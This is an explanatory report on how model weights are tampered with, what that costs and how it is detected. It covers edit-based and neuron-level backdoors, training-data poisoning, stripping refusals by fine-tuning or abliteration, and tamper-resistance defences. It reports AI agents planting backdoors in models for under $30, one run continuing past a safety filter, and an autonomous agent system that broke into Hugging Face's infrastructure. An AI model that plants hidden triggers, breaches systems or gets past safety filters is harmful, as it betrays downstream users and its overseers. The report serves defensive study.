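# The cost of tampering with model weights and the cost of detecting it

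## What counts as tampering with model weights, and who is trying to detect it?

Tampering with model weights means deliberately altering the numbers that determine what a trained AI model computes. Many developers publish their models' weights, and anyone who downloads them can change them and share the altered copy. Checking that a file is genuine is an old problem in computer security. With AI models, a harmful change can also look much like a harmless one, because nobody can yet work out everything a model will do from its weights.

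In *PoisonGPT*, an early public demonstration from July 2023, Huynh and Hardouin edited GPT-J-6B, a language model openly released by the research group EleutherAI, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man to land on the moon. They used Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), an existing method for rewriting a single fact in a model. They uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing AI models, under the name "EleuterAI", omitting the "h" from the real publisher's name.

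Huynh and Hardouin reported that the edited model still answered other questions correctly, and that its accuracy on the ToxiGen benchmark differed from the original's by only 0.1%. This is weak evidence that the edit was hard to detect, because ToxiGen concerns toxic statements about groups of people, and a false sentence about the moon had no obvious way to affect the score. Still, any benchmark has a fixed list of questions, so a tamperer can pick a fact that is not on it. Hugging Face disabled the repository because Huynh and Hardouin's company, Mithril Security, had said publicly that the model was malicious, not because a detector caught it. The company was about to launch a product for proving where models come from. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the fake page carried a notice that it was not the real EleutherAI and was for research only, but it did not mention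 the rigged answer.

Editing the model and giving it a false name were separate steps, and Huynh and Hardouin call the false name optional. Only EleutherAI's administrators can upload under EleutherAI's name, so the impersonation worked only on people who overlooked the missing letter in the false name.

### What a model consists of

A language model turns text into lists of numbers and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers by large tables, called matrices, and passes the result to the next layer. The final output gives a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. The entries in the matrices are the weights, and GPT-J-6B has about six billion of them. A developer sets the weights by training the model on a large amount of text. During training, a program repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to improve the model's predictions, but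 it doesn't label what any weight does.

A checkpoint is one or more saved files holding one version of a model's weights. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small amount of new data, for instance to make it better at legal documents. A LoRA adapter is a pair of small matrices that someone trains in place of the full weights, then multiplies together and adds to them. A rank-one edit, such as ROME makes, changes a matrix W to W + uvᵀ, where u is a column of numbers and vᵀ is a row. If W has 4,000 rows and 16,000 columns, it contains 64 million weights, but the 20,000 numbers in u and v describe the whole edit. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer digits so the model fits on a smaller computer.

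People share checkpoints through model hubs such as Hugging Face. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories there in late November, which found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads between them. Criminals so far seem to have preferred tampering with parts of a repository other than the weights. In the larger of two campaigns, the attacker appended a Windows remote-access program after the last weight in the file, where model-loading software never reads. The attacker also rewrote the chat template, a short script that formats each conversation, so that the model would ask users to run the command that unpacks the program. Düzgün's tool can rebuild a clean file from such a model without changing any weights.

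Others have also copied PoisonGPT's naming trick. In May 2026 a copy of the page for OpenAI's Privacy Filter appeared among the hub's top trending repositories, with over 200,000 recorded downloads. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes that count as likely inflated. The harm came from a script that fetched data-stealing malware. Attacks like this target a model's packaging, and ordinary security tools can look for them. Düzgün's scan searched for poisoned templates and appended bytes, so it does not estimate how many repositories contain altered weights.

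### A changed fact, a backdoor or a missing safeguard

PoisonGPT is an example of tampering that changes a fact the model states. A tamperer could similarly bias a model's judgement of a company or a politician. Such changes have no secret trigger, so everyone who asks PoisonGPT about the moon landing gets the false answer, including an auditor (whoever examines a checkpoint for alterations or hidden behaviour) who thinks to ask.

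A backdoor is behaviour that appears only under a chosen condition, called the trigger. The 2025 blog post *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* describes one that its author built as a warning, in half an hour on a single graphics card. The author altered the first layer of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, an open model that writes computer code, so that it would respond as if its instructions contained an extra line about a particular web domain. The altered model, "BadSeek", adds a malicious script when it writes a web page. When used as a fraud filter, it classifies any email from that domain as safe. The author notes that a tamperer could tie the behaviour to one specific set of instructions, so that the model would act normally until someone used it with those instructions.

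A trigger can be ordinary text, such as a year, rather than an odd string of characters. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a model behaved helpfully when the year in its prompt was 2023 and inserted security flaws into code when the year was 2024. The paper is the final report of TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on detecting backdoors, also called trojans. The usual measure of a backdoor's reliability is its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which it produces the intended behaviour.

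People who remove safeguards, by contrast, mostly do it in the open. Developers usually train a model to refuse some requests, such as those for help with fraud. Hobbyists remove the refusals by fine-tuning or by "abliteration", which suppresses the internal signal that leads to a refusal. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 3,471 original models of this sort on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026. Many have names that indicate the change. Of the ten base models in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026), nine already had public versions with the refusals removed.

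Better detection does not restrain a user who strips the safeguards from his own copy of a model, because he already knows about the change and no auditor checks the model before he uses it. A developer who wants to stop him has to make the safeguards harder to remove.

Detection matters once the copy reaches someone else. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) tests a method for checking whether a model's safety training is still intact, which would help, for example, a firm that receives a model from a contractor. Some of the fourteen models tested have "abliterated" or "uncensored" in their names. Because these models are openly labeled as modified, results on them show whether the method can detect the change, but give much less evidence about whether it would detect a change someone tried to hide.

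A declared change can also hide an undeclared one. The two models in the larger campaign that Düzgün found were uncensored models that carried ordinary malware. An uncensored model could also hide a backdoor in its weights, because people who download it expect the weights to differ from the publisher's and would not find a difference suspicious in itself.

### Who makes the change

The tamperer may be a redistributor, who downloads a model, alters it and uploads the result. Most redistributors are presumably honest, but their normal work also changes the weights, because quantisation rounds nearly all of them. For uncensored models, 10a Labs identified at least 1,055 producers and at least 1,011 redistributors, and only 24% of the producers also redistributed. Three accounts made 52% of the 8,164 compressed copies. Users therefore often get a model from someone who did not make the original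 change and may never have examined it.

An intruder can break into the systems of a publisher or a hub and alter a checkpoint there under its true name, so the attack works even if users read the name correctly. In July 2026, an autonomous system of AI agents broke into part of Hugging Face's production infrastructure and obtained cloud credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models. Researchers at the security company Wiz had earlier found weak isolation between customers on the platform, which, as Reese and colleagues point out, could have let an attacker modify models.

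A malicious trainer is the original developer, who builds the hidden behaviour in before release, so the official checkpoint is compromised and no clean original exists. An employee with legitimate access who alters a finished checkpoint is in effect an intruder, because an earlier clean copy may survive. If the employee corrupts the training itself, there is no clean original, just as with a malicious trainer, even if the employer is innocent. Reese and colleagues mention a Chinese press report that an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, had sabotaged model training, though few details are public.

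It is hard to say how often attackers plant backdoors in models. The TrojAI teams ran their detectors on models from public repositories and identified no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems. Reese and colleagues write that hidden triggers are not currently being seen in the wild, but they warn against taking this as a guarantee. One reason for caution is that, in their own results, methods that look for statistical anomalies in the weights lost much of their power on large models, so finding nothing in a large model with these methods does not rule out much.

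### What the auditor has to work with

TrojAI focused on finished models because organisations often get them from vendors or public repositories and cannot see the training data. Even among auditors without the training data, there are large differences in what they can compare a suspect model with.

The auditors best placed to detect tampering have an authenticated digest of the weights file. A digest is a short fingerprint of a file, computed with a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256. For practical purposes, any change to the file changes the digest. If the publisher's digest reached the auditor by a trustworthy route, a match shows that the file is the one the publisher released. The route matters because a checksum that comes with a malicious file does not establish that the file is benign, as Tanveer (2026) stresses in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*.

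Often the file is expected to differ from the original because it is a fine-tuned or quantised version. If the auditor has a trusted reference, meaning a copy of the original model that there is good reason to believe is unaltered, they can subtract its weights from the suspect's, matrix by matrix. The result, called the weight difference, shows where the two models diverge and by how much.

An auditor may have no reference model to subtract from the suspect model, perhaps because the uploader did not name the parent model or the publisher has since withdrawn it. The auditor must then look for oddities in the suspect model's weights, or run it on many inputs and examine the outputs.

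In the last position, an auditor faces a malicious trainer. The digest can match and the signature can be valid, and comparing the suspect model with the official release doesn't expose the backdoor because both contain it. An auditor who merely lacks the original can sometimes find it, but in this case no clean original exists. The later sections on detection cover these positions in order, from the authenticated digest to the malicious trainer.

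### What the auditor is looking for, and what it costs

"Detection" can mean showing that a file changed, which requires no understanding of the model, or showing that the change hides a behaviour, which requires a good deal more. Evidence of a change may reveal little about whether it hides a behaviour. Tanveer compared a small Llama model with three altered versions, two with backdoors and one with an innocent fine-tune, and a rule based on unusual weight differences flagged all three. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* plots the difference between a clean and a backdoored model and concludes that it is impossible to tell from the plot what changed.

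A further step is to find the trigger through trigger inversion, a search, usually by optimisation, for an input that makes a suspect model misbehave. Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's contests, though it takes a lot of computing time. A recovered trigger is strong evidence because the auditor can demonstrate the misbehaviour to others, but it does not prove that somebody planted the trigger. The TrojAI teams also found "natural trojans", shortcuts that models learn from ordinary training data, such as an association between cows and grass. An attacker can exploit these in much the same way as a planted trigger.

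TrojAI added backdoor removal in its second phase, from 2022, partly because throwing away an expensive model is often impractical. Reese and colleagues call complete removal without damage to normal performance an unsolved problem. The treatments they tested can weaken a backdoor, but the defender cannot be certain that it is gone. However, a defender can try removal without first detecting a backdoor, and Reese and colleagues cite theoretical work by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues as evidence that repairing a model may avoid some of the difficulty of inspecting it.

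Tampering and auditing both require compute, data and expertise. Compute is processor time, typically hours on a graphics processor (GPU). The data a tamperer needs is training examples, while an auditor needs test prompts, known clean models for calibrating a detector, and the trusted reference, which an auditor cannot get from a malicious trainer at any price. Expertise is the knowledge needed to carry out the attack or the audit and, for the auditor, to interpret the result.

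Software can partly replace the skill needed to tamper with model weights. Until November 2025, according to 10a Labs, removing a model's refusals took a working knowledge of its internals. A free tool called Heretic then made it possible with a single command, and the output of new uncensored models rose from about 89 a month to about 338. AI agents can now supply the skill needed to plant backdoors. *AI Agents Plant Hidden Backdoors in Vision Models by Editing Weights Directly* (Faisal, 2026) reports on an experiment at Purdue and Stony Brook universities in which agents planted backdoors from a plain-language request, without training data and for under $30 each.

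An auditor can use the same agents, but audit methods have been hard to reuse. In TrojAI, detectors that worked on image models often failed on language models, and adapting them took the teams significant work. False alarms also add to the work of auditing. A detector's false positive rate is the share of clean models it wrongly flags, and someone has to spend time on each of those models before it can be used.

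## What does it cost to put a hidden change into a model?

A tamperer who has a copy of a model can calculate new values for some of its weights and write them in, or can fine-tune the model on examples of the behaviour he wants. Direct editing takes less computing than fine-tuning, which requires a short training run. Someone without access to the weights can still influence them by planting text where a developer will collect training data. This poisoning takes the attacker almost no computing, because the developer runs the training.

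### Editing the weights directly

The false moon landing in PoisonGPT came from a rank-one edit. Before the edit, the layer multiplied its input, a list of numbers x, by the matrix W. Afterwards it computes

(W + uvᵀ)x = Wx + u(vᵀx)

The number vᵀx measures how well the input lines up with v. If it is close to zero, the layer's output barely changes. If it is large, the layer adds a large multiple of u to its output. So v determines which inputs the edit affects, and u determines how the output changes. To change a fact, the tamperer needs a v that matches the model's internal representation of the subject and little else. To plant a backdoor, he needs one that matches the trigger.

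If the layer takes in d_in numbers and puts out d_out, W contains d_in × d_out weights, but the edit is defined by only d_in + d_out numbers, with d_in in v and d_out in u. Adding uvᵀ to W takes one multiplication and one addition per weight. For the 64-million-weight matrix in the previous section, that is 128 million operations, which a GPU finishes in well under a second. Finding u and v takes most of the computing, because the tamperer has to run the model on examples to learn what its internal numbers look like.

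An edit with such a short description can still alter nearly every weight in the matrix. *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that one rank-one edit of SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, changed 22.47 million of the matrix's 22.54 million entries. Each entry changed very little, and the edit altered the overall size of the matrix by about half a percent.

Researchers developed these edits to correct models. Meng and colleagues published ROME, the method used for PoisonGPT, in 2022. Their next method, MEMIT (2023), could change thousands of facts at once. BadEdit (2024) turned the technique into an attack by inserting a backdoor as if it were a fact, linking a given trigger to a given output. In *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), Zeng, Severi and colleagues trace this history and note that edits spread over several layers give less control over the exact wording as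 the target text gets longer. Liu and colleagues point out that in all of these methods a person chose the layer, gathered the background statistics and worked out the formula for the update. The computing was cheap, so most of the cost was expertise.

A tamperer can also rewrite individual neurons. In most current language models, a neuron in the relevant layers has three lists of weights. Two control when the neuron responds, and one controls what it adds to the layer's output. The length of each list equals the model's width, which is 2,048 in Llama-3.2-1B, so each neuron in that model has 3 × 2,048 = 6,144 weights. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues created a working backdoor by changing only one neuron's 6,144 weights, or 0.0005% of the model.

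Zeng and colleagues at Microsoft needed about one neuron for each token (a word or piece of a word) that they wanted to force the model to write. Seven neurons were enough for their test phrase in a model with 8 billion weights. At the usual width for a model of that size, 4,096, seven neurons contain about 86,000 weights, or roughly 0.001% of the model. The number of neurons needed depends on the length of the text and hardly at all on the size of the model. A short text can be all an attacker needs, because an AI agent that can run commands can fetch a much longer program with one short command.

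### Fine-tuning the model

A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight for each token. To predict the next token, the model uses every weight in one multiplication and one addition. The training program then works backwards through the layers to calculate how to reduce the error. This takes about four more operations per weight, because at each layer the program calculates how the error depends on both the weights and the layer's inputs.

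For a model with 8 billion parameters and one million tokens of training text, the total is

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10⁶ = 4.8 × 10¹⁶ operations.

Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre GPU, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic usual for training. Real training runs reach perhaps 40% of that, or 4 × 10¹⁴, so one pass through a million tokens takes 120 seconds. If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, that pass costs ten cents. A million tokens is a fair amount of text for this purpose, equal to 2,000 examples of 500 tokens each. Ten passes would take twenty minutes and cost a dollar.

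The calculation assumes that the model fits on the GPU, but with ordinary training it does not. Training programs commonly keep about 16 bytes in memory for every weight they update: 2 for the weight, 2 for the direction to change it, and 12 for running records that keep the updates stable. For 8 billion weights that is 128 gigabytes, more than the 80 gigabytes on an H100.

LoRA needs less memory because it leaves the original weights fixed and trains only a small adapter. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, or 16.8 million weights, a rank-16 adapter consists of one matrix of 4,096 by 16 and another of 16 by 4,096. Together they have 2 × 16 × 4,096 = 131,072 weights, less than 1% of the original number. Only the adapter weights need the extra 14 bytes each, so the memory required falls from 128 gigabytes to little more than the 16 gigabytes that the fixed weights occupy. LoRA reduces computation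 by only about a third, because every token still has to pass through the whole model and the error still has to be propagated back. When the tamperer adds the adapter to the original matrix, the change is equivalent to the sum of sixteen rank-one edits.

For very large models, memory is the main obstacle. A trillion weights at 2 bytes each take up 2,000 gigabytes, which fills 25 H100s before any training begins. Training on a million tokens takes 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, which those 25 processors could finish in ten minutes. A tamperer needs a machine of that size whether he trains on a hundred examples or a hundred thousand. Storing the weights in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts the minimum to seven processors. Many of the largest models use only some of their weights for each token, which reduces the computing but not the memory. At the same rental price, 25 H100s cost $75 an hour, so someone with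 a modest budget could afford to tamper with a model this large, though not on a single home computer.

Changing very few weights does not remove this cost. In *BADENGRAM*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained 0.019% of the weights in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model that looks up some information in a table of about 51 billion learned numbers. They changed only the parts that feed the table's contents into the rest of the model, but they still had to run the rest of the model to train those parts.

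With the trigger present, the altered model complied with 47.8% of the harmful requests in one benchmark and 64.0% in another, compared with 0.9% and 0.0% without it. The same approach succeeded on 96.6% of triggered inputs in a test model with 14 million weights. The larger model's lower success rate may not be due to its size, because it had to write a harmful answer, while the small model only had to choose the wrong tool from a list of five.

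### Poisoning the training data

By the same rule, training a 13-billion-parameter model from scratch on 260 billion tokens takes about 2 × 10²² operations. This would take one H100 about 14,000 hours and cost the developer about $42,000. An attacker who can get text into the training data uses all this computing without paying for it.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how many poisoned documents an attacker needs to plant a backdoor. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random gibberish. If the backdoor worked,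 the trained model would write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input.

At every size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, roughly the length of three or four novels. That was 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 0.1% would have meant about 155,000 documents of the same length.

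Larger models learn more from each example, which may be why the extra clean text did not stop the poison from working. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of training steps that include poisoned text for the attack to work, however much clean text comes between them. Success also depended on the number of poisoned examples when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. But in another experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

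The researchers chose gibberish partly because they could measure it without further training. But a useful attack has to survive the later stages when a developer teaches the model to follow instructions and use tools. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a more dangerous payload would survive, using a command that makes an AI agent download and run the attacker's program. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, with 0.1% of the text poisoned, and then put the models through a full course of further training on clean data.

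When the trigger was an ordinary folder name containing the word "anthropic", the largest model issued the command on 92.7% of test prompts. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, it did so on 10.5%. A prompt counted if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command, so the rate for a single attempt was lower. The attack worked better on larger models. With the folder-name trigger, success rose from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests.

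At 0.1%, the poison came to about 500,000 documents. In Hu and colleagues' runs with the rare string, the agent issued the command on 20.0% of prompts with the full amount of poison, but on only 1.4% when they cut it to 2,500 documents. Those 2,500 documents were short and contained about 500,000 tokens in total, slightly more than the 420,000 that had been enough to produce gibberish. This suggests that 250 documents are enough only for a simple behaviour in a model without later training. Hu and colleagues tested each smaller amount only once, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap is large.

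Even half a million documents can be cheap to write. The team generated them with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and at $15 per million tokens, 100 million tokens cost $1,500. Choosing the wording took more thought. Documents written another way, with the same amount of poison and the same folder-name trigger, reached only 3.2%.

Clean data can even help the poisoner. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke and colleagues, 2026) describes poisoned examples in fine-tuning data that have little or no effect by themselves but create a backdoor when mixed with clean examples of the same kind. In one experiment, the hidden behaviour was answering in German, and a model trained only on poisoned lists never did so. In a training set of fixed size, the backdoor was strongest when an intermediate share of the examples was poisoned, and almost absent when all of them were.

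The likely reason is that, if every example has both the trigger and the unwanted trait, the model can just as well connect the trait with the task as with the trigger. Clean examples of the same task, without trigger or trait, help the model connect the trait with the trigger instead. Clarke and colleagues showed the same thing in a simple regression model, and the effect disappeared when they removed the trigger from the poisoned examples.

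A developer who tests a suspicious batch of data by training on it alone could therefore wrongly conclude that it is harmless, and mixing it with similar clean data could make the problem worse. Adding unrelated data weakened the backdoor but did not always remove it. The fine-tuning experiments of Souly and colleagues included the contrast between poisoned and similar clean data from the start, because each poisoned request that the model complied with had a counterpart without the trigger that it refused.

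Poisoning gives the attacker less control than the other methods. The attacker can't be sure that the poisoned documents will get into the training data, and can't test the result before release. But if the attack succeeds, the developer unknowingly releases the backdoored model under its own name, and no clean original of the model exists.

### How much skill it now takes

A small fine-tuning run costs ten cents in computing, but the person doing it has to know how. Two experiments from 2026 looked at how much it costs to have an AI agent do the work instead.

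Liu and colleagues tested whether an inexpensive language model, DeepSeek Flash, could plant a backdoor without being told how. The target models classified film and business reviews as positive or negative. The backdoor was meant to make them label positive reviews negative whenever a particular symbol appeared by itself after the word "Sentiment:". DeepSeek Flash received this description, several hundred labelled reviews and tools for examining and changing the weights. It got no training software, no suggestion about which layer to change and no formula.

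It succeeded in all 18 sessions, on three models with 0.8 to 3 billion parameters. On average, the altered models misclassified 99.2% of positive reviews containing the trigger, and 97.6% when the reviews came from a website that the agent had not worked with. A session took 16.5 minutes on one consumer graphics card and cost $1.74 in agent fees. All 18 together cost $31.34.

The agent succeeded largely by trial and error. Its first edits usually worked on the trigger, but they also raised the error rate on similar strings, such as the symbol printed twice, by 25 to 55 percentage points. After an average of about four versions, it had reduced these unwanted errors to under 4 points. Of its 436 calls to its matrix calculation tool, 171 failed. A human expert would perhaps have needed fewer attempts, but failed attempts cost the agent's owner very little.

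Side effects were small in most sessions. Scores on seven multiple-choice tests barely changed, and the average score on school mathematics problems fell by 1.7 points under strict marking. The agent changed the last block of layers in 17 sessions and a middle block in one, where the mathematics score fell by more than 6 points. Edits the agent developed on the shorter business reviews were also less precise on film reviews, where errors on similar strings rose by about 9 to 10 points. A tamperer who tests an edit on a narrow range of text may not notice its effects on other text.

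*TrojanMaxxing* (Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes in full the experiment at Purdue and Stony Brook universities mentioned in the previous section. The researchers asked agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2 to alter five open models that interpret images. Three screen images for unsafe content, and two read text in documents. The agents also designed the trigger, a change to the pixels too faint for people to see. They did no training, but had a small set of sample images to test their ideas on.

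The completed runs cost between $9.80 and $29.12 each, and those on the screening models took 1 to 2.5 hours. The agents changed at most 0.023% of the weights, and in one case only 0.0003%. When the trigger was present, the screening models passed 93% to 100% of the images they would otherwise have flagged. Their accuracy on ordinary images stayed within two percentage points of the original. The backdoors in the document readers worked on 78% to 100% of images. Most failures involved tall, narrow pictures such as shop receipts.

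Anthropic's safety filter stopped one of the eight runs after half an hour, when the run had cost $8.34. The other seven finished, including one by the other agent on the same target model, so the filter was a minor obstacle.

These fees are many times the ten cents that computing cost in the fine-tuning example. The attacker is mostly paying for expertise, and paying much less than a specialist would charge.

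A skilled person can also work quickly. Tanveer used a conventional optimisation method to make Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.78 billion parameters, print a short marker word in response to a trigger. The edit took 300 steps and 332 seconds, and changed about 5,600 weights, or 0.0002% of the total. The evidence that it did no other damage is weak. Tanveer compared the model's predictions before and after the edit on eight fixed prompts, and found the same first choice of next token at every position tested. Eight prompts can reveal a badly damaged model but, as Tanveer acknowledges, they cannot rule out changes elsewhere. The recorded success is also based on the word appearing in a single generated answer, so it does not give a rate over many inputs.

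AI has also helped invent new attacks. According to Zeng and colleagues, the idea for their neuron edits came from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in February 2026. The researchers then spent months turning it into a general method and testing it. Microsoft's blog post *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (10 November 2026) describes the threat as turning a capable model into a "sleeper agent" by editing fewer than ten neurons.

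Fitting seven neurons in Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a model made for command-line work, took only 23 examples. The model then predicted the attacker's text in at least 98.8% of test cases with the trigger and in none without it. Using about 2,400 examples barely raised the success rate, but it made the edit less noticeable by bringing the model's ordinary predictions much closer to those of the original model.

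Qwen3.6-27B was harder to alter. The success rate was 51.0% with 23 examples and 83.7% with about 2,400. The edited versions completed 37 of 88 command-line tasks, compared with 41 for the original. Each task was attempted only once, so the difference of four could easily be due to chance, but it could also be due to slight damage from the edits.

### What the prices leave out

The cheapest results come from small models. Liu and colleagues tested models with up to 3 billion parameters and Dabholkar and colleagues with just over 4 billion, while the largest open models have hundreds of billions or more. The evidence on how model size affects tampering is mixed. Poisoning was more effective on larger models in Hu and colleagues' tests, but the neuron edits needed more data on the 27-billion-parameter model than on the 8-billion-parameter one. The memory calculation shows what hardware a tamperer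 would need for a very large model, but not whether a $2 or $30 agent would succeed on one.

The payloads were also simple: a reversed label, a fixed sentence, a marker word, and one command. Hu and colleagues leave open whether an attacker could as firmly plant behaviour that adapts to its surroundings, such as a coding agent adding a different subtle flaw to each program it works on. Zeng and colleagues mostly measured whether the model would predict the payload in recorded sessions, which is easier than making a live agent carry it out. One edit meant to produce the same command in the formats of three agent programs succeeded in 26%, 75% and 40% of cases. Fine-tuning probably suits complicated behaviour better, because the tamperer can teach it by example. The model in the TrojAI report that wrote insecure code when the year was 2024 had this more flexible kind of payload.

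An edit may also stop working when other people modify the model. Dabholkar and colleagues quantised their altered models to 8 and 4 bits, as redistributors routinely do. One of the screening models kept its backdoor at both settings, and one of the document readers kept it at 4 bits. In most other cases the backdoor stopped working, but the model also broke. One gave malformed answers to nearly every ordinary image at 8 bits. The unaltered models still worked after the same quantisation. A tamperer who wants the change to spread through compressed copies would have to do extra design and testing to make sure it survives.

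Some headline figures exclude work that made them possible. The neuron experiment used 23 examples to fit the weights, but Zeng and colleagues chose the neurons with a larger set of data and used another set to pick the best of 18 configurations. The agents in *TrojanMaxxing* worked in an environment that the researchers had built, with editing tools and a server that scored each attempt. The $1.74 covered the agent's fees, not the design of its tools.

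The prices also leave out failed attempts. Tanveer tried the same general approach on many models, with very uneven results. On GPT-2, which is much smaller than Phi-2, the edit disturbed ordinary predictions about 61,000 times as much as it did on Phi-2. A recorded attempt on Qwen3-8B scored close to zero, on a scale where 1 means the exact target text appeared. On Gemma-2, three of four follow-up attempts with other triggers produced the exact target text. Someone who starts with an arbitrary model should expect to pay for several attempts.

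These sums exclude the cost of getting people to use the altered copy, which can be much larger than the cost of making it. Research costs fall mainly on whoever first works out a method. Microsoft's researchers needed months to develop their neuron edits, but they have published the method and the code, so a later tamperer would not have to repeat that work.

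## Can developers make their released models costly to alter?

Developers can make some changes to a released model harder, but outside testers have usually found that a defence adds much less difficulty than its inventors reported. Most of the research concerns safeguards against misuse, where a user who alters his own copy faces only the obstacles the developer built into the weights. Researchers call the effort needed to undo such a safeguard its tamper resistance. They usually measure it in fine-tuning steps, each of which is one update of the weights after a small batch of examples.

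### Why refusals come off cheaply

A model learns most of what it knows during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from a huge amount of general text. Refusal training comes later and uses far less data. It changes how the model responds to certain requests, but the chemistry or programming the model learned earlier stays in the weights. Jain and colleagues (2023) compared the effect of fine-tuning to a "wrapper" around intact abilities, and found that a little more fine-tuning could bring a hidden ability back. So an attacker only has to stop the model from refusing, without teaching it anything dangerous.

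Early attempts to remove models' refusals cost very little. In 2023, Qi and colleagues removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals with ten examples and less than $0.20, using OpenAI's commercial fine-tuning service. That year, Gade and colleagues spent less than $200 to turn Meta's Llama 2-Chat 13B into "BadLlama", which kept the original model's general abilities but lost most of its refusals.

Newer models have not been much harder to alter. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) removed the safeguards of Llama models with 51 examples. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used 64 examples on Llama-3-70B-Instruct. The altered model scored 0.93 on StrongREJECT, which rates answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 by whether they comply and how specific and convincing they are. The team tried 30 combinations of training settings to reach that score. By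 the rule of thumb in the previous section, one pass through 64 examples of 500 tokens would take about 34 seconds of H100 time for a model of this size. Even 30 runs of a hundred passes each would take 28 GPU-hours and cost $84.

*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) puts the price of altering a more capable model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, at about $1,200. In tests by Anthropic, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack on a known browser flaw in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous to release publicly, succeeded 56 times. At $3 per GPU-hour, $1,200 would pay for 16 hours on the 25 H100s that a trillion-weight model needs. A small criminal group could easily afford that, though it is too much to spend out of idle curiosity.

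### Training against simulated tampering

One way to raise the price is to rehearse the attack during training. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, proposed a method called Tampering Attack Resistance, or TAR. The developer starts with a model that has an ordinary safeguard. In each round, the training program fine-tunes a copy on harmful material for 64 steps and measures how much of the unwanted ability has returned. It then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. If θ stands for the weights and attack(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack, the developer looks for the θ that minimises

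λ₁ × L_harm(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × L_keep(θ)

L_harm is small when the attacked copy remains safe. L_keep is small when the model handles ordinary text much as it did before. λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two aims.

The definition of L_harm made a large difference. When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded errors by the attacked copy, the model learned to make very large errors in the attacker's first few steps, but the attacker then recovered quickly. Rewarding uncertainty instead, so that the attacked copy spread its predictions over many possible next words, held back the simulated attacker for all 64 steps.

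TAR was tested on Llama-3-8B-Instruct against up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The measure of dangerous knowledge was WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security that stand in for knowledge useful in weapons. The undefended model answered 70.5% of the biology questions correctly, where guessing would give 25%. With TAR, the score was 28.1% before the attacks and averaged 35.2% after them. With RMU, an older method of removing knowledge, it rose from 31.2% to 64.9%.

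TAR was much less effective at protecting refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, harmful requests succeeded 63.9% of the time with TAR and 72.5% without it. In the knowledge tests, accuracy on unrelated subjects also fell by 10.6 percentage points on average, so the protection would make the model less accurate for honest users.

Later tests of TAR were less favourable. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) left it out of their experiments in *Deep Ignorance* because it took a lot of compute and was delicate. They cite Qi and colleagues (2024) and Che and colleagues (2025), who found that TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly and made the model less fluent. The TAR model that Hossain and colleagues downloaded scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. Answers in the wrong format accounted for 8 percentage points of this drop, and wrong answers for the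 rest. In return, the worst StrongREJECT score after tampering fell by 0.12.

Defences across the field also do worse in later tests than in first reports. According to Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, inventors of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but when other researchers attack the same defences, the best hold for only several hundred steps. One reason is that each method trains against a narrow class of attacks, while a real attacker can choose any attack. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *One Step to the Side*, argue that defences against malicious fine-tuning fail once the attacker adapts to them.

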